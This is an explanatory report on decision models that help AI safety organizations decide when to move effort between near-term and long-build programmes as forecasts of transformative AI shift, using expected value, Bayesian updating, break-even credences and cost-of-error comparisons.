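# Decision models for when AI safety organizations should switch strategy as evidence about AI timelines changes

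## The decision and the terms it is stated in

AI safety organizations are research groups, policy institutes, training programmes and funders that try to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm. They have to choose their work without knowing how soon transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilization drastically, will arrive. Some work is useful only if it is years away, and some is most valuable if it is close. Toby Ord, a philosopher and senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, offers some rough markers of transformative AI in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026): AI that could take over from humanity if its goals turned out wrong, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. Ord sets the bar this high so that it works as a deadline, since events are likely to disrupt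 any plan that would produce results only after that point.

If the leaders of an AI safety organization knew when advanced AI would arrive, they could pick the work that fits that date. But they have only evidence about the date, which arrives unevenly and often reverses. They must therefore decide repeatedly, given what they believe now, whether to keep their present strategy or change it.

### Why a timeline is a distribution

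A timeline is the time until transformative AI or another named AI milestone. People usually quote it as a year, but it is properly a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to each possible date and can leave some for "not this century". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of this kind from an expert survey. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that outdoes strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so the date at which arrival becomes as likely as not is later than 2050.

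Ord's main illustration comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee well known for expecting powerful AI soon. The milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As of March 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution had these features:

| Feature | Meaning | Kokotajlo, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak (mode) | The single most likely year | 2028 |
| Median | The date by which arrival is as likely as not | 2030 |
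| 80% interval | The range that leaves a 10% chance at each end | 2027 to some point after 2050 |

All of these describe one curve. They differ because the curve is lopsided. The milestone cannot arrive before today but can arrive decades from now, so probability is concentrated in the near years and then declines slowly. Kokotajlo put only 27% on arrival by the end of 2028, the peak year, so it would be a mistake to read "2028" as a prediction that the milestone will arrive by then.

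Journalists made almost exactly this mistake with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of AI development. When it was published, 2027 was the group's most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. Newspapers then compared 2027 with the group's newer medians and reported the whole difference as a change of mind, as the group complained in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but only from 2028 to late 2030. An organization that compares its most likely year from one forecast with its median from another could see a shift of a year or more that never happened.

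The March figures are out of date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance of essentially the same milestone before 2028. The shape of the curve is what matters here, and Ord's own curve has a similar shape but is much broader. For transformative AI, Ord gave a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of three to 100 years. The median was still 2038 in July, when Robert Wiblin recorded the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026).

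Ord thinks nearly everyone's distribution should be broad, for two reasons. Well-informed people disagree about the date, and a forecaster with a narrow distribution treats it as very unlikely that some of the others see things more clearly. Many of these people also have broad distributions themselves. The argument from disagreement seems weaker for a forecaster with good evidence that the others lack, such as someone who can watch research speed up inside an AI company. It looks sound for most organizations, which read the same public forecasts as everyone else.

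People who seem to disagree about timelines can also both be right if the distribution is broad. On Ord's distribution, the world could change drastically within a few years, but ten or twenty years is more likely than just a few. Planners run into trouble when they plan for one of these possibilities and ignore the other. Ord divides Kokotajlo's March distribution by US presidential term and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A plan that fits only the most likely term therefore covers only 35% of the probability.

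### Work that pays off soon and work that pays off late

In the Wiblin interview, Ord compares the situation to that of a town near a volcano, where experts disagree about when it will next erupt. If it erupts within a year, there is no time to build defences and the town needs an evacuation plan. If it erupts in ten years, the town has time to build earthworks to divert the lava. Which project is worth more depends on when the eruption comes.

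AI safety work divides in a similar way. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several examples in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026):

- Detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready to use now are most valuable if the time is short. With more time, better techniques may replace them.
- Outreach to high-school and college students is worth much less if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. The students need years to become researchers or officials.
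- Support for candidates in state or junior national elections pays off through later careers, since a first office is a stepping stone to a more influential one.
- A strong AI safety community in China would take a long time to build. It also matters more on long timelines, because China is then more likely to be at the frontier.

The example of China shows that a late date gives slow work time to finish and also changes which countries, companies and governments the work needs to reach.

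Slow work can be very valuable when it has enough time. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance and Ord did not yet know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. Faster hiring could not have achieved this in two years, because people had to train, publish and earn trust in sequence.

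In this report, a near-term programme is work that produces results within about two years, such as policy work inside AI companies. A long-build programme is work that needs five or more years to produce results, such as founding a research field. Real programmes don't divide this neatly. As Forethought points out, research aimed at short timelines also builds a community that can turn to other problems if there proves to be more time. An organization that chooses the wrong programme therefore usually still gets some value from its work.

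An organization can switch, moving all or nearly all of its effort from one programme to another, or reweight, moving part of its effort in steps as its beliefs about the timeline change. For example, a group of 20 would be switching if it closed its fellowship scheme and moved everyone to company policy work, and reweighting if it moved two people this spring and perhaps two more in the autumn.

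### Expected value and Bayes' rule

To choose between programmes, the leaders need a credence for each timeline, which is the probability they assign to it. *Bayesianism* (Metcalf, 2022) introduces the view that probabilities can represent degrees of belief and that a set of rules governs whether those beliefs are rational. Someone with a credence of 0.3 that transformative AI will arrive within three years is as confident of it as they would be of drawing a red ball at random from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red.

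Expected value combines credences with payoffs. Multiply the value of an option in each possible world by the credence in that world, and add up the results. Ord applies this to writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real impact. Ord's credence in transformative AI within five years is about 1 in 5, and a book that comes too late is worth nothing on this reckoning, so if V is the value of a book that comes in time:

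0.8 × V + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8V

The risk of being too late reduces the project's expected value by a fifth, far less than "it might all be for nothing" suggests. An advantage of 25% over the best quick alternative is enough to make up for this, provided the alternative would deliver its full value whether or not the project is too late. In the interview, Ord accepts that a five-year project might lose as much as half its expected value this way, but argues that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise have ten times the impact.

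The expected value of a decision depends on what people knew when they made it, so an author whose book comes out too late may feel foolish but may still have chosen correctly. The same is true of organizations, where people are probably more tempted to judge a strategy by its outcome because a board or a funder is watching.

Credences should move when evidence arrives, and Bayes' rule fixes how far. The easiest version to use is the odds form, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out: the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Odds compare two hypotheses directly, so a credence of 0.25 corresponds to odds of 1 to 3. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an organization starts at 0.25 for a short timeline and then sees a result twice as probable on a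 short timeline as on a long one:

(1 : 3) × (2 : 1) = 2 : 3, a credence of 2/5, or 0.40

The result doubles the odds of a short timeline from 1 to 3 to 2 to 3, which raises the credence only from 0.25 to 0.40. If a later result is twice as probable on a long timeline, the credence returns to 0.25. An organization that had switched at 0.40 would then have the same credence as before the first result, but it would already have changed its strategy and spent the resources needed to do so.

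Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio is easy, but the ratio is hard to estimate in practice because someone has to judge how surprising a result would have been if timelines were different from what they actually are.

### The running example

Every calculation uses the same invented organization, whose numbers are all illustrative. The organization has 20 staff and plans over three years. It can run a near-term programme, a long-build programme or a mixture of the two. Its leaders consider two possible worlds, one where transformative AI arrives within three years and one where it arrives later or never. Their credence in the first is p, so their credence in the second is 1 − p.

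The leaders can read p off a timeline distribution, but its value varies widely between forecasters. Ord's 80% interval in March began at three years, which leaves 10% for anything sooner, so p would be 0.10. Kokotajlo's distribution at the time gave 28% by January 2029, a little under three years away. The November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues would put p at 0.35 to 0.65 or higher, since those figures cover little more than one year of the three. The expert panel's answers work out at about 20% by 2039, so p would be less than about 0.20. Part of the spread arises because these forecasts concern different milestones. Even so, it would be odd to base the example on any single value, so the later steps examine the organization at several values of p.

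Reducing the whole distribution of arrival dates to two worlds is a drastic simplification, and the resulting error mainly affects the long-build programme. Transformative AI arriving in year four counts as "later", but work that needs five years would still be unfinished. How much this matters depends on the forecast. Ord gives a 10% chance of arrival within three years and about 20% within five, so roughly a ninth of the later world's probability falls between years three and five. In Kokotajlo's March forecast, 35 of the remaining 72 percentage points fall in the four years from January 2029, and a five-year programme begun that March would have been incomplete for about the first two of those years. The near-term programme has the same problem to a lesser degree, because transformative AI could arrive in the first year. A programme's payoff in each world therefore has to be an average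 over the arrival dates in that world.

The leaders first estimate what each programme achieves in each world, which depends on leverage (how much a given effort improves the outcome if a particular timeline is correct), and compare the loss from switching too early with the loss from switching too late. Next, they work out how far new evidence should move p, whether more evidence is worth having, what values of p should trigger a switch or a switch back, and whether to act now or wait. Finally, they choose between a full switch and a gradual shift, allow for other organizations that respond to the same news, and test the resulting rule against past cases.

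## Estimating what each strategy achieves on short and long timelines

The payoff table for the running example has four entries, one for each programme in each world. To fill in an entry, the leaders assume that its world is the real one and estimate how much better things would turn out if all 20 staff spent three years on its programme than if the organization did nothing. This estimate measures leverage, so it leaves out how likely that world is, which is included later through p.

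Extra safety work can be more valuable on the less likely timeline. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. Its model assumes that we don't know how hard the safety problem is, in which case the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of total effort. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years then helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The value of one extra researcher-year is proportional to 1/x, where x is all the effort that anyone will put in before AI arrives. If AI arrives early, x is small, so each extra researcher-year is worth more.

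The value of work on the early scenario, relative to work on the later one, is a product of three ratios. They are how likely the scenarios are, how well today's work fits them, and how much total effort the later one will receive compared with the early one. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and the medians gave:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

They estimated that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, but the other two ratios gave work on early AI 15 times the leverage, making it about three times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt then tried a second model in which work done today attracts more work later. This reduced the leverage ratio to 3, and 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later scenario came out about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions. The estimates were also very uncertain, with those for the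 ratio of total effort ranging from 1.4 to 30. The 20-year cut-off is now far too late to be useful, but separating probability from leverage works for any cut-off.

### Why the same work is worth more in some years

Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), described five effects that make the value of work depend on when people do it:

- Nearsightedness: a distant danger is hard to see clearly. Early work may address the wrong problem, or a problem that others would have solved anyway with better tools.
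- Course setting: if a field is heading in the wrong direction, a correction is worth more the sooner it comes.
- Self-improvement: a lasting gain in skill or efficiency pays off for longer if it comes early.
- Growth: time spent on recruiting or fundraising produces more labour later. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well yield a hundred later hours.
- Serial depth: some work consists of stages that people must finish in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before the next. Ord was least certain about this one.

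Nearsightedness favours waiting, and the other four favour starting early. Ord thought specific research done too soon might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much as ordinary work. In 2014, when surveys put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, this reasoning meant building the field first and leaving most of the specific research for later.

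With three years left, the same factors support nearly the opposite choice. Nearsightedness is mild because the companies and techniques that matter will probably be the current ones, and growth has almost no time to compound. Leaders therefore have to judge each factor separately for each timeline. Nearsightedness least affects general-purpose resources such as money, political influence and committed supporters, since people can direct them at whatever turns out to matter.

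### What a reduction in risk is worth

In a January 2026 Forethought note, Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill point out that the value of preventing a catastrophe depends on how good the future would be without it, which may vary with the date. Most discussions of leverage leave this factor out.

Taylor and MacAskill consider three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, an American company that leads today will very likely get there first, in a world much like the present one. Capabilities will probably rise very fast, and the AI safety community will have money that it has no time to spend well. If it happens by 2035, the leader will probably still be an American company, but it could be a Chinese company or one that isn't prominent today. Governments and businesses will have had a decade to get used to AI. If it happens by 2045, China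 and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation will probably be slower, which could give safety researchers time to use large amounts of human-level AI labour.

The note then divides impact into two kinds. AI takeover here means that AI systems seize control from humanity.

Takeover impact = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

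Trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future if there is no takeover × chance of no takeover

Preventing an AI-assisted coup is an example of work with trajectory impact. For takeover impact, the authors had to estimate how good the future would be on each timeline. They treated its value as the chance of reaching a nearly ideal future, and each of them estimated four factors and multiplied them:

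| Chance of the following, given no takeover and success on the rows above (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a great-power war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
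| Those people reflect well and bargain successfully with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Resulting value of the future, as stated in the note | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor estimates that the future is worth 29% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one (0.27/0.21), and MacAskill estimates 54% more. The note's headline range of 30–50% comes from these two figures. Both also value 2035 above 2045, Taylor by 93% and MacAskill by 58%. Taylor's four factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, so the 93% should be nearer 75%. This error doesn't affect the comparison between 2027 and 2035.

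These numbers are weak evidence. Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the third and fourth rows, where Taylor calls the figures "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure about the fourth. The authors had expected the longest timelines to have the best futures but changed their minds during the exercise, mainly because China is more likely to lead on long timelines. They admit that redoing the estimates on another day could rank the shortest timeline highest. They consider the concept more important than the figures, which seems right. An organization could reasonably ignore the 30–50% but should still ask what its risk reduction would be worth on each timeline.

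Going by this range, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could cut it there by more than roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would meet that threshold, because skilled people are the scarce resource when time is short. Funders probably wouldn't meet it, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before new projects can hire and train anyone. A later date leaves time to scale up and perhaps to pay for AI researchers as well. For work on trajectory impact, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour timelines of ten years or more, since the chance of avoiding takeover is higher there.

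A funder planning for AGI in 2035 may have reason to spend some of its money before then. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models the best spending schedule and tentatively concludes that funders should collectively spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. It puts the actual rate at 3% at most.

### The disagreement between Greenblatt and Ord

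Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts much of Ord's argument for broad distributions but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. Greenblatt's comment on *Broad Timelines* gives three kinds of reason that affect different parts of the calculation.

Some reasons to prioritise short timelines concern leverage. Short timelines are more neglected and more dangerous, and work is easier to target when less will change before advanced AI arrives. People may also think better about a problem that is close and concrete. Another reason is that short timelines have a high probability. Greenblatt gives about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated in under two and a half years, and a 50% chance that it will be in under five. Finally, Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if timelines turn out to be long, while work aimed at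 long timelines would be less useful if they turn out to be short.

The growth of the field supports the point about neglect. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical AI safety staff is growing by 21% a year. At that rate, the field would be about 4.6 times its present size in eight years, and one person would be a much smaller part of it. But an organization that grew as fast as the field would keep its share, so the argument is stronger for an individual researcher than for a programme that trains researchers.

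The argument from danger depends on how high the risk is overall, as Greenblatt acknowledges. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on* (2026), describes how it can favor working on either short or long timelines. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may lie in unusually short timelines. If catastrophe is very likely, long timelines may be the only ones in which anyone can still succeed. More danger means more leverage only up to a point, because outcomes are usually easiest to change when they are most in doubt. For example, work that multiplies the odds of survival by 1.1 raises a 50% chance of survival to about 52.4%, but a 5% chance only to about 5.5% and a 95% chance only to about 95.4%.

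*Timelines to what?* (Trevor Levin, 2026) shows how much leverage can matter. Levin considers a master's degree that takes up 2027 and 2028 and then makes someone 40% more effective until 2036. Greenblatt had endorsed a rough split of when the important decisions about AI will be made: 15% before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% later. On that split, the student gives up 15 points and gains 40% of 45, which is 18, so the degree is worth it. To account for leverage, Levin then triples the weight of the years before 2029, divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three, and rescales the total to 100%. The student now gives up 44 points to gain about 17. The multipliers are crude, and Levin says they could be totally wrong. They come from a 2024 survey at the funder Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question.

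Ord's essay already contains most of a reply. Ord gives the example of the book, which keeps 80% of its expected value, and also points out that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. The main example is work whose results compound, such as Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. Ord and MacAskill launched it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord thinks the AI safety community underrates projects like this, but grants that neglect sometimes matters more than the risk of being late.

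The 80% figure covers only the probability of being late, so it isn't enough by itself to answer Greenblatt. Suppose a quick project is worth 1 on a long timeline and, using Levin's multiplier, 3 on a short one. If the short timeline has a 20% chance, the project's expected value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The book is worth nothing if it is late, so to match the quick project it would have to be worth 1.4/0.8 = 1.75 times as much on the long timeline. Without the multiplier, the required ratio was 1.25. If the chance of being late were 50%, which is closer to Greenblatt's view, the book would have to be worth four times as much as the quick project on the long timeline.

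So the disagreement is largely about how much better the slow project is. A slow project with a tenfold advantage is the better choice in all these cases, but one with a twofold advantage is better only on Ord's probabilities. Ord's examples are successes, so they may make large advantages look more common than they are. An organization's leaders would need to include the fields and movements that never grew in their average.

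### Filling in the running example

These are the payoffs for the invented organization. All four numbers are illustrative.

| | Transformative AI within three years | Later or never |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near-term programme | 10 | 4 |
| Long-build programme | 2 | 8 |

The units are arbitrary, but every cell has to use the same ones because the leaders will add across each row and compare the totals. A payoff of 8 has to mean twice as much good as a payoff of 4, counting whatever value the leaders place on the future.

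The programme suited to the short world achieves 10 there, and the one suited to the long world achieves 8 there. These values assume that the organization has slightly more leverage in the short world, which is a cautious version of Greenblatt's view. If a future without takeover is worth 40% more in the long world, roughly the middle of Forethought's range, the 8 corresponds to 5.7 units of risk reduction (8/1.4). The best programme in the short world then reduces risk about 1.75 times as much as the best one in the long world, a larger gap than 10 to 8 suggests.

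These numbers also depend on who does the work. The estimate of 10 is for an organization whose staff already have access to AI companies. A new organization with no contacts might estimate 3 instead. Delaney argues that people inside AI companies and in key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is.

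The 4 and the 2 are estimates of how well each strategy's work transfers to the other timeline. A 4 means that near-term work keeps 40% of its value if transformative AI comes late, and achieves half of what the long-build programme would have. Some of what the staff built would last, such as safety procedures that a company still uses and working relationships between colleagues, but much of it would not. *Broad Timelines* describes how different 2035 could be, with new leading companies after a crash and a Chinese chip industry that has pulled ahead. Policy work tailored to today's companies would lose most of its value in that world.

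The score of 2 means that long-build work keeps a quarter of its value if transformative AI comes early. The right score depends on how the programme is run. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, a guide from early 2025, adapts a typical long-build activity to a short deadline. It advises student organizers to protect their own research time and to recruit graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. It also recommends planning for successors, partly because timelines could be longer than expected. A field-building programme run this way might score 3 or 4 in the short world, though probably less than 8 in the long one. One reason to keep the short-world score low is that a person who commented on the guide regretted founding a student club because direct work had since proved much more valuable.

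A table with 40% in one direction and 25% in the other reflects a mild form of Greenblatt's claim about transfer. Leaders who think he is wrong should change those two cells, not p. Delaney also claims that moving from short-timeline work to long-timeline work is easier than the reverse. This claim is about later choices, so it does not belong in this table, which values each programme as if the organization kept it for the full three years.

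The long-build programme's value of 8 in the later world also depends slightly on the forecast, because it is an average that includes arrivals in years four and five, when the programme is worth less. Suppose the programme is worth 2 if AI arrives in those years and 8.75 if it arrives after them. Ord's distribution puts about a ninth of the later world's probability in those two years, which gives an average of 8. Kokotajlo's March distribution puts about a quarter there, which gives 7.1. The examples use 8 throughout, but an organization that adopts a much shorter forecast should recalculate this value as well as p.

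### Mistakes in filling in the table

Counting probability twice is easy when the people scoring the programmes already have a view about timelines. Someone who thinks an early arrival is unlikely may mark down the whole first column, and then the leaders multiply by p as well. Take p = 0.40. The correct totals are:

Near-term: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4

Long-build: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6

If the scorers have already multiplied each entry by the probability of its world, the totals become 3.04 and 3.20, and the long-build programme appears better. Asking them "If you knew for certain that it would arrive in two years, what would this work achieve?" helps prevent this.

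Leverage can also be counted twice. Levin's 44% for the years before 2029 is a planning weight that already includes leverage, but it is easy to mistake for a credence. Leaders who started from a credence of 15% but entered 44% as p would reverse their decision, because the long-build programme leads by 7.1 to 4.9 at p = 0.15, while the near-term programme leads by 6.6 to 5.4 at p = 0.44.

Another mistake is to score each programme only on the timeline it was designed for. At p = 0.40, the near-term programme then scores 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 and the long-build programme scores 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so the long-build programme again scores higher. These scores leave out each programme's expected contribution on the other timeline, which is 2.4 for near-term work and 0.8 for long-build work.

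Scores should measure how much the organization can change the outcome, but people sometimes score how bad the outcome is instead. If the organization could do nothing useful on a short timeline, every strategy should score zero in the short-timeline column, even though that timeline may well be more frightening.

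## Comparing the cost of switching too early with the cost of switching too late

Suppose the invented organization now runs its long-build programme and its leaders are thinking of switching to the near-term one. They can get the timing wrong in two ways:

- The late error: transformative AI arrives within three years and the organization hasn't switched. It achieves 2 when it could have achieved 10, a loss of 8.
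- The early error: transformative AI arrives later or never, and the organization has already switched. It achieves 4 when it could have achieved 8, a loss of 4.

Staying with the long-build programme risks only the late error, so its expected loss is 8p. Switching risks only the early error, so its expected loss is 4(1 − p). The two are equal when:

8p = 4(1 − p), which gives p = 4/(4 + 8) = 1/3

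This is the break-even credence. Above 1/3 the near-term programme has the higher expected value, below 1/3 the long-build programme does, and at exactly 1/3 both are worth 6. The numbers are illustrative, but the same steps work for any table in which each programme does better in its own world. If L is the cost of the late error and E is the cost of the early error:

Break-even credence = E/(E + L)

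The break-even credence would fall to 4/20, or 0.20, if the late error cost 16 instead of 8, and rise to 8/16, or 0.50, if the early error cost 8 instead of 4. Doubling both costs would leave it unchanged, because it depends only on their ratio. Leaders can therefore use the formula without estimating either cost, as long as they can say roughly how many times worse one error is than the other.

The near-term programme's advantage is 12p − 4, which is positive only when p is above 1/3. Ord's 0.10 and the expert panel's figure of under 0.20 are both well below that threshold, so leaders who accept either should stay with the long-build programme. Kokotajlo's March figure of 0.28 is slightly below it and gives an advantage of −0.64. The November range of 0.35 to 0.65 is above it and gives an advantage of 0.2 to 3.8. An organization that accepts 0.35 would therefore gain very little by switching,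 and the cost of changing strategy would probably cancel the gain.

Leaders who agree about p may still disagree about L. Suppose one director estimates L at 15 and another at 1, and the board finds them equally credible. Their break-even credences are 0.21 and 0.80, which average about 0.5. The board should instead average their estimates of L, which gives 8, so the right break-even credence is still 1/3. Averaging the break-even credences would make the organization switch too late, because it gives too little weight to the possibility that L is very large.

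### From a break-even credence to a date

Some plans require choosing a date rather than deciding yes or no. For example, a group writing emergency procedures for AI companies has to decide when to have them ready. Each year the procedures are late costs c_L, and each year they are early costs c_E, perhaps because the staff gave up slower, more valuable work to finish them.

Suppose the group postpones its date by a month, and let F be the probability that transformative AI will have arrived by the original date. If it has arrived, the group is a month later than it would have been, which costs a month's worth of c_L. If it hasn't, the group saves a month's worth of c_E. Postponing is worthwhile as long as (1 − F) × c_E is greater than F × c_L, so the best date is the one at which they are equal:

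F = c_E/(c_E + c_L)

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule. A newspaper seller must order papers before knowing how many customers will come. If a paper costs 60 cents and sells for a dollar, each missed sale loses 40 cents and each unsold paper loses 60. The seller should order enough to cover demand on 40% of days, since 40/(40 + 60) = 0.40. In the AI case, the arrival date corresponds to demand and the planned date to the order. Each year late is like an unsold paper, and each year early is like a missed sale.

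Delaney thinks the reasons to focus on shorter timelines are a bit stronger than the reasons to focus on longer ones, and so suggests focusing on roughly 30th-percentile timelines, which means planning for the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI has arrived. Under the rule, this corresponds to c_E/(c_E + c_L) = 0.30, so each year late costs about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as each year early. Delaney did not derive the percentile this way and calls it very simplistic, but an organization can use the ratio to check whether it agrees with the percentile. In the running example, the late error costs twice as much as the early one, and applying that ratio to dates would give the 33rd percentile.

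The date depends on the forecast. These are the dates for several cost ratios under the March 2026 distributions. The entries for the 30th percentile, and Kokotajlo's for the 20th, are rough interpolations.

| Cost of a year late ÷ cost of a year early | Percentile | Ord | Kokotajlo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50th | 2038 | 2030 |
| 2.3 | 30th | About 2033 | Early 2029 |
| 4 | 20th | 2031 | 2028 |
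| 9 | 10th | 2029 | 2027 |

Changing the cost ratio from 1 to 9 moves the date by nine years on Ord's distribution and by about three on Kokotajlo's. So the cost ratio deserves more attention from people with broad distributions, while people who expect AI soon need only a rough estimate of it.

Two organizations could both follow Delaney's suggestion to plan for the 30th percentile and end up with opposite strategies, because forecasts place that percentile at very different dates. The November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues place it in 2027, which leaves about a year at most. On Kokotajlo's March distribution, work would have to take no more than about two years to finish in time. On Ord's distribution, a five-year programme that began now would finish in late 2031, before the date in the table. The expert panel's answers place the 30th percentile in the mid-2040s, which leaves time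 for much longer work.

The rule also assumes that each extra year of lateness does as much harm as the one before. Often most of the loss comes at once. Ord's book, for example, is worth nothing whether it is a month or ten years late. Suppose being late causes a fixed loss K. Postponing by a year then adds an expected loss of K times the chance that AI arrives during that year, and avoids a loss of about c_E from being early. The group should be ready before the yearly chance of arrival, given that AI hasn't arrived yet, rises above roughly c_E/K. If missing the deadline is as bad as ten years of being early, this threshold is 10% a year. Ord's figures imply about 4% a year until 2031 and between 6% and 7% from then until 2038, so the group could hold off for now. Kokotajlo's March figures implied about 11% a year until January 2029 and 15% in the four years after that, so the group should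 already have been ready.

### What a late switch loses

Near-term work is useful only for a limited time, and most of the loss from switching too late comes from missing that period. Policy work inside an AI company, for example, matters only while people at the company still make the decisions that the policy covers. They may stop making those decisions before or after the forecast milestone. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates several events that people conflate when they talk about timelines, including the creation of an AI system with particular abilities, its effects on the physical world, and a point of no return after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. An organization should base its deadline on when its own work will stop being useful. If it expects that to happen a year before the forecast milestone, every date in the table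 above moves a year earlier.

Near-term work takes less time than founding a field, but the near-term programme in the example still needs up to two years to produce results. If the leaders switch six months before transformative AI arrives, they will get only a small part of the 10, because their staff still have to learn how a company works and earn the trust of the people who run it.

Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is therefore one way of switching too late. Ord expects the date to remain uncertain until shortly before the events, when only the bluntest responses will still be possible.

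### What an early switch loses

An organization that leaves a long-build programme gives up the growth the programme would have had. For example, if a training network's output grows by 20% a year, after ten years it is 6.2 times what it was at the start. If the organization drops the network for three of those years and then resumes it at the same size, output after ten years is only 3.6 times the starting level, which is 42% less than without the pause. The loss is greater than the 30% of the time spent paused because the pause removes the last and largest years of growth. In practice, the network would probably also shrink during the pause.

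Ord nearly made a similar mistake with *The Precipice*, a book about the largest risks to humanity. He hesitated to start it because AGI might have been too close, but there turned out to be time. Ord now considers it one of the best things he has done, since many people working on these risks say it inspired them. After it came out, he thought there wasn't time for another book, and he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. The cost of ruling out a project too early is easy to miss because nobody sees what it would have achieved.

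Switching too early can also damage an organization's credibility. If it explains the switch by naming a year, and that year passes without the expected developments, people may dismiss both the organization and its wider concerns. Ord observes that academics may intend a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. In March, Ord expected some of these complaints in 2027 because so many people had heard of *AI 2027* as a precise prediction.

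When Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, the AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built its national policy around a fantasy. According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry and thought people had oversold the scenario to him. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario "to prevent misunderstandings" about what the year in its title meant. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that two of the forecasters who had moved their dates later in 2025 moved them earlier again in the first quarter of 2026. By November 2026, the group expected AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 after all.

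So the group lost credibility before the named year had begun, over a date it later returned to. This suggests that the loss depends much more on what the audience thinks someone predicted than on whether the prediction was reasonable. It also suggests that an organization can avoid much of the loss by saying that it is moving staff to company policy work because there is a 35% chance of a short timeline, without claiming that AI will arrive in 2028.

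Exhaustion is harder to avoid. Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (June 2025) compares two emergencies. Alarming people who are trapped in a burning house makes sense because it gets them to act. If the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, alarm is a bad strategy, because nobody can stay in a state of fight or flight for that long. People end up frightened and tired, and the danger remains the same. Valentine believes this has happened in the AI risk community over about two decades, and proposes something like a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls to a set level. Under this proposal, if the situation in January 2028 feels basically as it did in mid-2025, people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom.

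The evidence for this is one person's observation of one community, and Valentine admits that the proposed psychological explanation, early trauma, would be hard to disprove. But the comparison of the two houses doesn't depend on that explanation. An organization can probably ask staff once to work evenings and postpone holidays because AI is two years away, but would find it much harder to ask again two years later.

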